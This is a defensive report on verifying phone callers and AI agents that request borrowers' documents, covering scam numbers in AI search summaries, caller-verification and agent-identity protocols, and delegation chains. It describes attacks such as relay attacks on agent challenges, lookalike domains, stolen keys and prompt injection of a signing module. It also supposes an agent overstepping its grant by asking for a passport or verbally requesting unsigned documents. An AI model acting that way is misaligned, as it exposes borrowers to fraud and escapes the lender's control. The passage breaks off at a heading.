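Android Authority reports that Alex Rivlin, a business owner trying to book a shuttle for a Royal Caribbean cruise, found a scammer's number in Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results. He rang it and shared his credit card details, and unauthorised charges followed. He had followed anti-fraud advice by placing the call himself, to a number that no caller had given him. The person who answered knew what the shuttles cost and where they stopped, according to the Washington Post account quoted in Slashdot's *Google's 'AI Overview' Pointed Him to a Customer Service Number*.

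According to the same account, scammers post such numbers on review sites and message boards as a company's customer service line. If enough pages repeat the claim, a search engine or chatbot may treat it as true and include the number in its results, so the scammer doesn't need to contact the victim.

Other cases suggest that Rivlin's was not isolated. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, refers to repeated cases and financial losses. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) summarises a WIRED report that the problem was continuing. The problem also predates AI answers. AARP, the American organisation for older people, has heard from people defrauded after searching for customer service lines of companies including Wells Fargo.

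It's unclear how often AI tools give out a scammer's phone number. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, is based on 178 questions about companies' phone numbers, such as Chase Bank's, put to seven AI tools. But a wrong number may be out of date, belong to another department or not exist, so 36% is not the chance of reaching a scammer.

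These cases show that a phone number can be dangerous even if the caller didn't supply it, because the same criminals may have planted it where the customer will look. The borrower is safer with a number from her loan agreement, an old statement or an app she already uses. A lender could print its number prominently on every document it sends.

### Noticing that something is missing

Most of these checks depend on the borrower deciding to look. ING Poland tells customers to treat a missing notification as a warning sign, so a busy person on a call has to notice that no notification has arrived.

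Research on websites suggests that people often go ahead even when a security indicator is missing. Some banks used to show each customer a picture the customer had chosen, so that its absence would reveal a fake login page. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter and colleagues removed the picture while bank customers did ordinary online tasks. Most of those using their own accounts entered their passwords anyway. Participants playing a role were even less careful, which is another reason to think that ViKing's success rates were inflated.

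In *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Thompson and colleagues studied a sign somewhat like a verified caller name. The Chrome browser used to display a company's legal name beside the web address if the company had passed stricter vetting. In a large field experiment, the researchers hid the name from some users, and it made no clear difference to their behavior.

Both studies tested signs that people could easily overlook while doing something else. A borrower who opens her app to check a call is already paying attention, and Revolut's red banner is easier to notice than those signs. The findings are more worrying for a borrower who never becomes suspicious and so never opens the app.

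Google's *Protect yourself from likely scam calls* describes an Android feature that checks some bank calls for the borrower. When a call appears to come from a participating bank, the phone checks with the bank's app whether it is genuine and hangs up if the bank can't confirm it. It also ends calls that display a number the bank uses only for incoming calls. The first partners were Revolut, Itaú and Nubank, according to Jetstream. The borrower doesn't need to notice anything, but she must have the bank's app installed and have signed in before. The feature covers only calls that appear to come from the bank, so an impostor who calls from an ordinary mobile number and claims to be from the bank will probably get through.

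Westpac, another Australian bank, rings customers inside its app, but an unanswered call becomes an ordinary phone call after 15 seconds. Its home-loan team is among those that call this way, according to Westpac's *What is SafeCall?*. The switch to an ordinary call helps Westpac reach more customers, but it means they can't assume that an ordinary call is fraudulent.

Keeping documents from reaching a criminal is harder than keeping money from reaching one. A bank can delay or stop a transfer because the money passes through its systems. Security Management reports that Dutch banks and phone companies have proposed checking whether a customer is on a call when making a transfer. A lender can't stop a passport photo sent to an impostor's website, because the photo never passes through the lender's systems. Even if the lender accepts uploads only through the customer's account, a criminal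 can still text the customer a link to his own site.

The account-only rule can protect even a borrower who suspects nothing, provided that she normally sends documents through her account. She opens it to do what the caller asked and finds no request there. She doesn't have to remember a security check, but she does have to resist sending the file in a new, less familiar way.

### Checking the caller without an account

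A proposal from October 2026 would let a phone check a caller even if its owner had never dealt with the organisation before. Pothapala, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *BVI*, suggest storing organisations' public keys and authorised phone numbers on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single company controls. If the borrower's lender had registered, a call would work like this:

1. The lender's calling system identifies the lender to her phone.
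2. Her phone sends back a fresh random number.
3. The lender's system signs a message that includes the random number, the lender's identifier, the number it is calling from and the time.
4. Her phone looks up the lender's record on the blockchain and runs eleven checks, including whether the signature is valid, whether the lender uses that phone number, and whether anyone has revoked the credential.
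5. The phone shows the call as verified, not verified (with a reason) or blocked.

This counts as a separate channel because the phone gets the lender's key from the public record, not from the caller. Unlike STIR/SHAKEN, which can only verify a number, BVI links the call to an organisation, so it could help a first-time applicant, who has no app to consult. Someone must still check each organisation's identity before registering it.

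BVI adds three more layers. Phone companies can record the number they received as they passed the call on, which helps reveal whether someone changed it. The two ends can compare compact fingerprints of the audio to detect whether someone replaced it after the call began. Software also checks for synthetic speech and can withdraw the verified label if it detects any.

That last layer would be a serious problem for a lender's AI agent. BVI treats synthetic speech under a valid credential as an attack, because a criminal may have obtained the key. But a genuine AI agent also has a synthetic voice, so its call would lose the verified label if the detector worked well. The design would need a way for a lender to declare in advance that its caller is an AI.

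Pothapala and colleagues built a prototype that passed all 27 automated tests on a local blockchain. The tests show that the registry and its rules behave as intended, but not that the system works on real phone calls. In a simulation with five phone companies along the route, each with a one-in-four chance of taking part, BVI detected 20.6% of changes to the number when the attacker made them at random points, but only 5.9% when the attacker knew which companies were taking part. The checks on the lender's credential don't depend on those companies.

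The researchers did not test the system with real carriers, measure how long the checks take on a phone, or evaluate any synthetic-speech detector. They tested the audio comparison only on artificial speech. A criminal with a stolen key could pass as the lender until the lender revoked the key, unless the speech detector caught him.

They haven't tested how people would interpret the labels either. An impostor could call without a credential and claim to represent the lender once the borrower answered. The call wouldn't carry a verified label, but neither would a call from her dentist, so she would have to realise that the missing label mattered for this caller.

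## Proving which organisation runs an agent

BVI would work much the same whether the lender's caller was a person, a recording or an AI agent. Researchers and standards bodies are also designing checks specifically for AI agents, usually under the name "agent identity". An agent's identity consists of an identifier, which is a name others can use for the agent, and a way to prove that the name belongs to it.

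Organisations nearly always use a digital signature to prove that they run an agent. Signatures are a mature technology, so most of the difficulty is in getting the borrower's software to find the right public key and make sure that the agent that signed is also the agent on the phone.

### Operator, model, software and instance

An agent has several identities at once. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the trained model, the configured agent built on it and the running process, and warn that confusing them leads to solutions that don't fit the problem. A customer also has to consider who operates the agent, which none of those three necessarily reveals.

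| Identity | In the borrower's call | What she learns from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | The lender | Which organisation answers for the call |
| Model | The language model that writes the agent's replies | Almost nothing, because an impostor can use the same model |
| Software | The model with its instructions and tools, perhaps from a vendor | Little, because other lenders may use the same product |
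| Running instance | The one process handling her call | Nothing by itself, but it can tie a signature to the call |

A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model, wouldn't help her, because nothing in it proves that the model contacting her is the one it describes.

Identifying a running instance is harder. One configuration can run as thousands of processes at once, and some large firms issue short-lived certificates to tell them apart. Otsuka and colleagues point out that such a certificate authenticates "the container and not the content". It can prove that a process is running on the lender's systems, but not that the process will ask only for what it should.

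The borrower therefore needs to know who the operator is and that the agent on her call belongs to it. The lender needs to know more, such as which process asked for a passport by mistake. Many firms would struggle to find this out. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. A shared key could still prove to the borrower that the call came from the lender.

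The terminology is still unsettled. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Participants discussed how they had not clearly distinguished identifying a piece of software from identifying one instance of it. Flanagan adds that some purposes may not require identifying the agent at all.

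### How the idea developed

In an early and influential proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggested giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with the system could use the ID to look up, for example, whether it had a safety certification or whom to contact if it malfunctioned. They thought IDs were most warranted where AI systems could have large effects, such as when making financial transactions or contacting real people, and the borrower's call is close to both.

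By 2026, much of the work concerned agents that deal with other software. Companies had begun connecting agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets agents use tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets them pass each other tasks. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) argues that neither protocol verifies who an agent is. MCP has an optional authorisation layer, but the paper cites a security scan of about 2,000 MCP servers that found no authentication on any of them. Designers responding to this problem mainly wanted to help servers decide whether to let an agent in, and gave less thought to how a person decides whether to trust an agent that contacts them.

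### Where the public key comes from

In the simplest design, the lender publishes its agent's key on its own website. Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) supports this. The agent's identifier contains the lender's web domain, and the borrower's app downloads a short file from that domain over a secure connection. The file lists the agent's public keys, the dates each key is valid from and until, and the protocols the agent can use. If the app trusts the domain, it can trust the key, because only the lender should be able to put files there.

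The file also carries a signature, which Prakash says would reveal tampering even if an attacker took over the domain. That seems too optimistic, because the key for checking the signature is in the same file. The attacker could replace the key and sign the altered file with the new one, and only an app that had saved the old key would detect the change.

AIP offers agents that exist only for a single task an identifier that is itself a public key. The borrower's app doesn't need to look up the key, but the identifier alone doesn't show whose agent it is. To establish that, the app would also need a signature on the short-lived key, made with the lender's long-lived key.

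Other designs rely on an outside body to vouch for the agent. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, use decentralised identifiers (DIDs), which their owners create without asking a central registry, and verifiable credentials, which are signed statements in a standard format. A check works like this:

1. The agent's controller, which could be the lender, generates a key pair and registers the agent's identifier on a blockchain.
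2. An issuer verifies claims about the agent and signs a credential that states them.
3. A party that wants to check the agent sends it a fresh random number.
4. The agent signs the credential together with that number and sends back the result.
5. The checking party verifies both the agent's signature and the issuer's.

The checking party can also ask for evidence of the agent's current state, such as its workload, because a credential issued last week may no longer be accurate. When Xu and colleagues tried the system on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, delays stayed within seconds and fees below one dollar. However, the design assumes that controllers and issuers do their jobs correctly. This leaves much of the borrower's problem unsolved, because an impostor controls its own agent and may try to fool an issuer.

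Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in 2025 and an IETF working group took up, is a method for signing web requests. The operator publishes its public keys on its domain, and its agent signs each request it sends to a website. The signature covers the website's name, so a different website can't reuse it, and also covers an expiry time. This could help a payroll firm's website recognise the lender's agent when it collects income data. The agent couldn't use this method when phoning the borrower, because a phone call involves no web request to sign.

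Speed isn't much of an obstacle to verifying agents this way. Prakash's faster implementation verifies a simple token, a signed message about the agent and its permissions, in 0.049 milliseconds, or about 20,000 a second. In a test with several agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. AIP also rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's tests, which covered six categories, including attempts to evade the audit record. This is good evidence that the software works as designed, but an impostor could still use a lookalike domain without breaking the software.

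### A challenge and a response

Suppose the borrower's lender publishes the toy key from earlier, the numbers 33 and 3, and keeps the number 7 secret. Suppose also that her app can exchange data with the caller during the call, which an ordinary phone call doesn't allow. When the caller asks for her passport and bank statements, she taps a button to check who it is. To keep the numbers small, the agent signs the random number directly, without hashing it first:

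1. The app picks a random number, 8, and sends it to the caller.
2. The agent raises 8 to the power 7 and keeps the remainder after division by 33. Since 8⁷ = 2,097,152 = 63,550 × 33 + 2, it replies with 2.
3. The app raises 2 to the power 3 and gets 8, the number it sent, so it accepts the reply.

The app must get the numbers 33 and 3 from the lender's domain or its own memory, never from the caller. Real challenges are long enough that they practically never repeat, so an impostor can't reuse a recorded reply.

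### The relay attack

An impostor can pass this check without the secret key by getting the lender's own agent to answer the challenge:

1. The impostor's agent calls the borrower and asks for her documents.
2. Her app sends it the number 8.
3. The impostor has meanwhile opened a web chat with the lender's genuine agent, posing as a customer who wants to check it, and sends it the 8.
4. The genuine agent replies with 2, as it would to any customer.
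5. The impostor forwards the 2 to the borrower's app, which calculates 2³ = 8 and tells her that the caller is her lender.

The lender's agent really did answer the challenge, so the app wrongly concludes that the lender's agent is the one on the phone, even though nobody has stolen a key or forged a signature. Cryptographers have long illustrated the problem with a novice who plays two chess grandmasters by post and copies each one's moves to the other, so that the grandmasters are unknowingly playing each other. Lenders' agents would be convenient targets for a relay because they can answer at any hour and within seconds.

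To prevent this, the agent can sign a description of what it is doing along with the random number. On the genuine call, it might sign this text:

"8; outgoing call to the borrower's number; two bank statements; upload in our app"

Suppose the text hashes to 5. Since 5⁷ = 78,125 = 2,367 × 33 + 14, the signature is 14. The app receives the text and the signature, hashes the text to 5, and calculates 14³ = 2,744 = 83 × 33 + 5, where the remainder matches the hash. It then compares the text with the data it already holds, including the random number it sent and the phone's own number, and shows the borrower the request.

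In the relay attack, the genuine agent is in a web chat with the impostor, so it would sign "8; web chat; no documents requested". If the impostor forwards this, the signature is valid, but the app rejects it because the text describes the wrong conversation. If the impostor edits the text, the signature no longer matches.

The signed text should record that the lender's agent made the call, because the lender can be much surer of a number it dialled itself than of one displayed on an incoming call. If the agent signed only "on a call with this number", an impostor could ring it while displaying the borrower's number, and the signed text would then help to deceive the borrower. Signing only the number the call comes from would also be weak, because impostors can display that number.

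Including the upload location in the signed text protects her even if a relay succeeds, because her documents still go to the lender. This works only if her app opens that location itself and she ignores any link from the caller.

Secure websites already have similar protection. The site signs details of the particular encrypted connection, so someone who relays the signature can't read or change what follows. An ordinary phone call has no end-to-end encrypted connection for a signature to cover.

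### Cards, lookalike domains and stolen keys

In A2A, each agent describes itself and its abilities in a file called an agent card, and Prakash notes that the identity on the card is self-declared. A signature on the card shows that nobody has altered it, but not that its contents are true. An impostor can write "document assistant for your lender" on a card and sign it with its own key. Cards can also mislead about an agent's abilities. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by the security firm Trustwave of how a malicious agent could use its card to dominate task allocation without faking its identity.

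A criminal could also register a domain that differs from the lender's by one hyphen and publish a key there. If the borrower's app relied on the domain the caller gave, it would download that key and confirm the signature, and she would have to notice the hyphen herself. The app would reject the fake domain automatically if it had stored the lender's domain when she took out the loan.

If a lender uses a vendor such as Kastle, the vendor's agent might identify itself with Kastle's domain, which the borrower has never heard of. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) suggests that a service with several agents could give each one its own subdomain and certificate. If the lender gave Kastle's agents subdomains of its own domain, the borrower's app would need to recognise only the lender's domain.

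A stolen key defeats all these designs, because the thief's signatures are valid. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns that keys and tokens often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. Many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them and so don't prove identity. The post recommends short-lived tokens and methods that make the sender prove it holds a secret key. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from attackers.

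Subramanian and Sengupta propose keeping the secret key in a separate module that the language model can't read. Prompt injection then couldn't make the model reveal the key, though it might still get the module to sign something it shouldn't.

Once the lender discovers that a key has been stolen, it has to revoke the key, and customers' apps have to stop accepting it. An app that checks signatures offline can't detect the revocation. An app that checks with a server each time detects it quickly, but the check takes longer and fails if the server is down. Subramanian and Sengupta consider the delay acceptable in most cases, and it surely is before someone sends a passport. For offline apps, the best protection is a key that expires soon. The sample key in Prakash's paper is valid for three months, so an offline app could go on accepting a thief's signatures for up to three months, compared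 with an hour at most if each key were valid for only an hour.

### Who vouches for the operator

Makers of browsers and operating systems keep lists of the authorities they trust to issue web certificates. No comparable list seems to exist for AI agents, and decentralised identifiers don't remove the need for one. Prakash calls trust in these identifiers circular, because an owner can prove control of an identifier, but anyone checking it still needs an outside reason to trust the owner. Otsuka and colleagues find that commercial products use incompatible credential formats and trust different authorities, so one app might accept a credential that another can't read.

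Whoever fills this gap will gain some power over which agents can reach customers. Subramanian and Sengupta observe that if domains serve as identities, domain name registrars become the central parties. GoDaddy, one of the largest registrars, has proposed a domain-based Agent Name Service, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Cloudflare, which proposed Web Bot Auth, also sells tools that websites use to block bots.

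Apps might mark a small lender's agents as unverified because the lender hadn't bought the right credential. Otsuka and colleagues list a "two-tiered web" among the risks of the OpenID Foundation's proposals. Flanagan points out that some companies may also want to identify agents for commercial reasons unrelated to security, because an agent that compares prices and buys without its user seeing an advert threatens their business models.

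The gatekeeping objection is serious for the open web, but it may be easier to answer for mortgages, because lenders generally need a licence anyway and a regulator could publish the domains of the firms it licenses. Borrowers' apps would then have a list that no seller of credentials controlled, though it would cover only one country's licensed lenders. Company registers could also help. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue*, names GLEIF, the foundation that oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers, among the organisations building ways to verify agents.

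### What an identity check gives away

Flanagan's main worry is privacy, because services that can recognise an agent each time it appears may be able to link everything it does for its user. Flanagan gives the example of someone whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A company that linked those details would know far more about the person than one that saw only a visit to an airline's website.

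This objection applies mainly to agents that act for customers. The lender's agent identifies the lender, which already knows who its borrowers are. But the borrower's app might reveal who her lender is if it asked an outside server whether the lender's key was still valid. The app could avoid this by regularly downloading the full list of revoked keys and checking it on the phone.

The signed description that stops a relay attack also creates a lasting record. Anyone who obtained it could prove that this lender had called this number to ask for bank statements. The app could delete the record after the upload, but the borrower might want to keep it in case of a dispute.

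### Why these schemes don't reach a person on the phone

Most of these schemes are for software that checks other software. In AgentDID, one AI agent checks another. AIP works over MCP, A2A and ordinary web connections. Prakash's list of seven properties required for agent identity doesn't include a way for a person to check a caller.

NIST's blog post describes the consumer case as harder because companies have little control over the agents their customers use and may mistake them for humans. The borrower has the opposite problem, because she has to check a company's agent.

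A web service can check who runs an agent much more easily than the borrower can. The agent contacts it over a data connection, and the service can refuse to do anything until it receives a valid signature. The borrower hears only a voice, and the signatures AIP uses are about 155 digits long. A short spoken code would be more practical, but an impostor could relay it.

The phone network doesn't have a ready-made way to send the challenge either. STIR/SHAKEN doesn't let the borrower's phone send back a random number, and BVI, which does, is still a prototype.

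The lender's app could carry the challenge over the internet, but an app can already show whether the lender is on the call, as Monzo's does, without an identity for agents. For existing customers, a signature would mainly add the exact terms of the request and evidence for a later dispute. First-time applicants without the app would benefit more, but phone makers would have to build the check into their phones, and someone would have to maintain a trusted list of lenders.

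### Standards work

NIST set out its plans for agent identity in February 2026 in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It asked how existing identity standards could apply to AI agents, including how to issue and revoke their keys and how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action. It proposed a project focused on agents inside companies, where it is easier to see and control what the agents do, and listed office work, security analysis and software development as possible uses.

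The initial project would not cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though later stages might include public-facing agents. To the borrower, every unexpected caller is an outside agent from a source she has no reason to trust yet, so the initial project would not cover her case.

According to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the description of a conference talk scheduled for 10 November, the concept paper received more than 600 formal responses and the demonstration project is still planned. The NIST centre responsible, the NCCoE, provides a summary of the comments on its web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invites feedback on a rolling basis. (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI".) NIST has also begun a series of blog posts on the subject, and the second, Booth's *Design Tenets for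 Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), appeared in October.

A separate NIST request for comments, on agent security, drew similar demands. Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare and others called for agents to have verifiable credentials, limited permissions and fast revocation, according to the Technology Policy Institute. Several of these companies sell products that would meet those demands. The institute also found a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. In its own response, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a gap between what people and agents require of identity systems and what organisations have put in place.

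Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, regulations and guidelines and rated only WIMSE/SPIFFE as ready for use. It identifies running processes and doesn't deal with permissions. A more ambitious IETF draft, AIMS, combines several existing standards, but when Prakash reviewed it, its authorisation section read "TODO Security". The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is exploring ways to tie an agent's credentials to its user. NIST describes this work as in its early phases, and it would help a bank recognise a customer's agent but wouldn't help a customer recognise the bank's agent.

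## Proving that an agent was authorised to ask

Suppose the lender's own agent phones the borrower and passes every check described so far. The call comes from the lender's number, her app confirms that the lender is on the line, and a valid signature ties the agent to the lender. The agent asks for two bank statements, as the lender wanted, and then for her passport, which nobody told it to collect. Perhaps its instructions were to "complete the borrower's file", and it found an empty field for identification.

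Nobody at the lender decided to ask for the passport, though no criminal is involved and nobody has tampered with the agent. In the overreaching call, which looks similar, someone at the lender had made that decision. Further proof of who runs the agent wouldn't show the borrower whether the lender authorised the request, so the borrower needs evidence about the request itself.

Software built on a language model is prone to this kind of error. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues point out that ordinary programs follow steps written in advance, while an agent works out its steps as it goes. They argue that instructions in a prompt aren't enough, and that a separate mechanism should limit what the agent can do, however the model interprets its task.

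### Tokens for the user, the agent and the delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prove that a person has authorised an agent to run errands online. It builds on two standards that many websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets people give one service limited access to their account at another. For example, they can let an online calendar read their itinerary from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the user is. A company such as Google acts as the OpenID Provider and issues a signed ID token about the user, which other services can check with the provider.

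Under their proposal, a person who wants an agent to book a flight would do the following:

1. She logs in to her OpenID Provider, which issues the usual ID token about her.
2. She registers the agent with the provider. An agent-ID token describes the agent, with a unique identifier and perhaps its abilities and known limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token, which lists what the agent may do and when the permission ends. It can also give an address where others can find out whether she has cancelled it.
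4. The agent presents the tokens to the booking site, which checks them before letting the agent act.

The delegation token is the new part. It refers to the other two tokens, for instance by including their hashes, so nobody can detach it and use it for a different person or a different agent.

### Turning plain language into limits

The usefulness of a delegation token depends on the limits written in it. South and colleagues distinguish the tasks an agent may perform from the resources it may use. Tasks such as "draft a financial report" are hard to define exactly, but software can list files and databases one by one. South and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing limits on resources with formal rules and treating plain-language descriptions of tasks as guidance.

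In one example, a user writes that the agent may work in the folders for "projectAlpha" but not in any financial folders. A language model converts this into formal rules that name the permitted folders and block one called "financials2023". The user reviews the rules, corrects them if necessary and approves them. Ordinary software then enforces them, so even an agent that someone has tricked can't open the blocked folder.

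A manager at the borrower's lender might similarly write, "Agents may ask for proof of income but not for identity documents." A language model could convert that in at least two ways:

- Block passports and driving licences, and allow everything else.
- Allow bank statements, payslips and tax returns, and block everything else.

Both look reasonable, but the first would let an agent ask for a birth certificate. South and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may miss such errors, particularly as the rules get longer, and they leave the accuracy of the conversion to future work. A lender has an advantage over their typical user because it can pay a specialist to review a single set of rules for thousands of borrowers, but any mistake the specialist missed would affect all those borrowers.

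### When the customer does the checking

In South and colleagues' framework, a person delegates to an agent and a service checks the agent's authority. In the borrower's case an organisation delegates and a customer checks. Most of the pieces have a counterpart:

| Booking a flight | Asking for bank statements |
| --- | --- |
| The user's ID token | The lender's certificate |
| The agent-ID token | A record of the agent and its public key |
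| The user's delegation token | The lender's delegation to the agent |
| The booking site | The borrower's app |

The main difference is who controls what the agent asks for. Someone who lets an agent read her calendar is sharing her own data, and the calendar service can refuse an agent that fails the check. The lender is delegating the power to ask for something that belongs to the borrower. A valid token can show that the lender told the agent to ask for the borrower's passport, but signing a token doesn't give the lender a right to it.

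Her app can enforce the limits only on what she uploads through it. Because there is no server between the agent and her documents, a failed check won't stop her from photographing her passport and emailing it.

### A chain for two bank statements

Lenders often buy their agents from vendors, so authority may pass from the lender to the vendor and then to the agent. The lender could give the vendor a copy of its own secret key, and the vendor could copy that key to every agent. Bucci and colleagues call this impersonation and compare it to lending a friend your personal entry code for a night club. You can't cancel the friend's access without changing your own code, and the club can't tell which of you came in. Delegation instead requires that each party's permission can be revoked separately and that each party's actions can be traced to it.

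Suppose instead that the lender signs a grant, a statement that passes limited authority to the vendor, and the vendor signs a narrower grant for one agent:

| | Lender's grant to the vendor | Vendor's grant to the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Bank statements (up to three), payslips, tax returns | Two bank statements |
| Borrowers | Anyone whose income the lender is reviewing | This borrower |
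| Upload address | Any upload page in the lender's app | Her own upload page in the app |
| Valid | Until 31 December | 9 a.m. Monday to 9 a.m. Tuesday |
| Public key it contains | The vendor's | The agent's |

The last row holds the chain together. When the borrower took out her loan, her app stored the lender's public key, but it has never come across the vendor or the agent. It uses the lender's key to check the first grant, finds the vendor's key there, uses that to check the second grant, and finds the agent's key there. With toy keys like the earlier ones, the checks look like this:

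| Signed text | Public key | Where the app got the key | Signature | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lender's grant, which hashes to 4 | 33 and 3 | Its own memory | 16 | 16³ = 124 × 33 + 4 |
| Vendor's grant, which hashes to 3 | 55 and 3 | The lender's grant | 42 | 42³ = 1,347 × 55 + 3 |
| Agent's request, which hashes to 2 | 51 and 3 | The vendor's grant | 8 | 8³ = 10 × 51 + 2 |

The remainder matches the hash in every row, so all three signatures are valid. The agent's request names the documents, the borrower and the upload page. It also includes a random number that her app has just sent and a description of the call, which protects against a relay attack.

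Valid signatures alone don't prove that the lender authorised the request. The app has to confirm five things:

1. Every signature is valid, and the chain starts with the lender's stored key.
2. The vendor's grant is no broader than the lender's in any respect.
3. Neither grant has expired, and nobody has revoked either of them.
4. The request falls within the vendor's grant.
5. The agent holds the secret key that matches the public key in the vendor's grant, which it proves by signing the fresh random number.

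If any check fails, the app doesn't open the upload page.

Let *S*₁ be the set of requests that the lender's grant permits and *S*₂ the set that the vendor's grant permits. The second check requires *S*₂ ⊆ *S*₁, meaning that everything in *S*₂ is also in *S*₁. The fourth requires the request to be in *S*₂. If both hold, the request is also in *S*₁, so the lender permitted it even though the lender has never heard of this agent. The same reasoning works for a longer chain, as long as each grant permits only requests that the previous one permits.

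If the vendor's grant didn't mention an upload address, an app might assume that any address is allowed, which would be broader than the lender's grant. The app should either reject the vendor's grant or apply the lender's limit. It should also never combine the permissions from separate grants. An agent might hold one grant for bank statements from this borrower and another for payslips from her neighbour. Combining them could appear to authorise a request for the neighbour's bank statements, which neither grant permits.

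Bucci and colleagues think that bans on passing authority on backfire, because people get round them by sharing secret keys or by forwarding other people's requests as their own. If the lender imposed such a ban on the vendor as a precaution, the vendor would probably run all its agents on a single key, and the lender couldn't tell which agent had asked for what.

### An added passport, a copied grant and a dismissed vendor

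What happens to an added passport request depends on who adds it:

| Who adds the passport | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The agent, in its request | Fails check 4, because the vendor's grant covers only two bank statements |
| The vendor, in its grant to the agent | Fails check 2, because the lender's grant covers only income documents |
| The lender, in its grant to the vendor | Passes |

Checking the chain catches the agent that tried to fill an empty field (first row), but not the overreaching call (last row), because the lender did authorise that request.

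The first row assumes that the agent lists the passport in the request it signs. It could instead sign a request for two bank statements and then say aloud, "And please email me a photo of your passport." All five checks would succeed, because they cover only the signed request. The app could help by showing everything the lender has asked for and providing exactly two upload slots, but the borrower would still have to ignore the spoken request.

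Suppose a thief finds copies of both grants in a poorly secured log and calls the borrower on Monday afternoon. The signatures are valid, the dates are fine and the request is within scope. However, the app sends a fresh random number, and the thief can't sign it without the agent's secret key, so check 5 fails. If the grants were bearer tokens, the thief would pass with the copies alone. A thief who also stole the key would pass, but would gain little, because they could only ask this borrower for two bank statements, for delivery to the lender, before 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

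The dismissed vendor is a harder case. At noon on Monday the lender ends its contract with the vendor and revokes the vendor's grant. The agent's grant has 21 hours left, and nobody has revoked it individually. If the app checked only the agent's grant, it would accept the request, so it must check the status of every grant in the chain. *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* (Madhira, 2026) likewise requires that revoking a grant invalidate everything derived from it.

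The 24-hour limit gives little protection against the vendor. If the app failed to check whether the lender had revoked the vendor's grant, the vendor could sign a new 24-hour grant every morning until 31 December. Short-lived grants at the end of a chain protect against thieves who steal an agent's key, but protection against a vendor depends on how long the lender's grant lasts and how quickly the app learns that the lender has revoked it.

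### What researchers have built and measured

South and colleagues offer no prototype or measurements. Madhira's May 2026 paper is also a proposal, but one of its scenarios resembles the borrower's call. An insurer's agent negotiates a settlement with a policyholder, within a set range of amounts and with rules about when to involve someone with more authority. The insurer delegates authority to the agent through an internal chain, and no step may increase it. Madhira argues that these limits should travel with the agent, so that another organisation can check them without a special arrangement with the insurer.

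Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, went further and built a working checker. Its "delegation grants" are much like those in the borrower's chain. The design requires seven checks, which cover the five above and also confirm that each grant has the right format and that the chain does not loop back on itself.

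The prototype processed 1,200 synthetic requests with chains of up to three grants. The verification step took about 7 milliseconds on average with no grants and about 51 with three. Checking the chains against records already stored on a simulated blockchain added about 24 milliseconds. A borrower on the phone wouldn't notice these delays. The exact timings may not be reliable, because the paper reports the same median and the same 95th percentile for chains of two grants as for chains of three, to a hundredth of a millisecond. Even if the timings were wrong by a factor of ten, speed wouldn't be a serious obstacle.

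All 1,200 requests were valid, so the batch shows that the checker accepts valid chains quickly. Saavedra Martinez reports that, in separate tests, it also rejected requests with altered signatures, widened permissions or broken chains. But the prototype never required an agent to prove, when making a request, that it held the right key, the check that stops someone from using a copied grant. It also ran offline on a single machine, and no one attacked it.

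The Authority Protocol, from the identity company ChainIT, deals more thoroughly with authority that changes. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a permanent record of what an organisation granted, to whom and within what limits. An auditor could therefore see what the vendor was allowed to do last Monday, even if the lender has since dismissed it. Anyone relying on a grant must still check the organisation's current authority record at the time, because the permanent record doesn't by itself prove that the grant is still valid.

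The protocol also tracks how much of a permission an agent has already used. In one example, a company's purchasing agent has $5,000 left to spend this month and proposes two $4,000 payments at once. The system reserves the money for one payment before approving it and refuses the other. Document requests need a similar rule. Under a grant for "two bank statements", an agent could ask for October and November, then for August and September, with each request within scope. To prevent this, the lender's app would have to record that the borrower had already sent two.

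Final approval in the Authority Protocol is a single-use credential for one exact transaction, and it expires within seconds or minutes. The AI model can propose a transaction but doesn't control this credential. Blackburn and colleagues, who are all ChainIT executives, report no test results.

### Payment mandates

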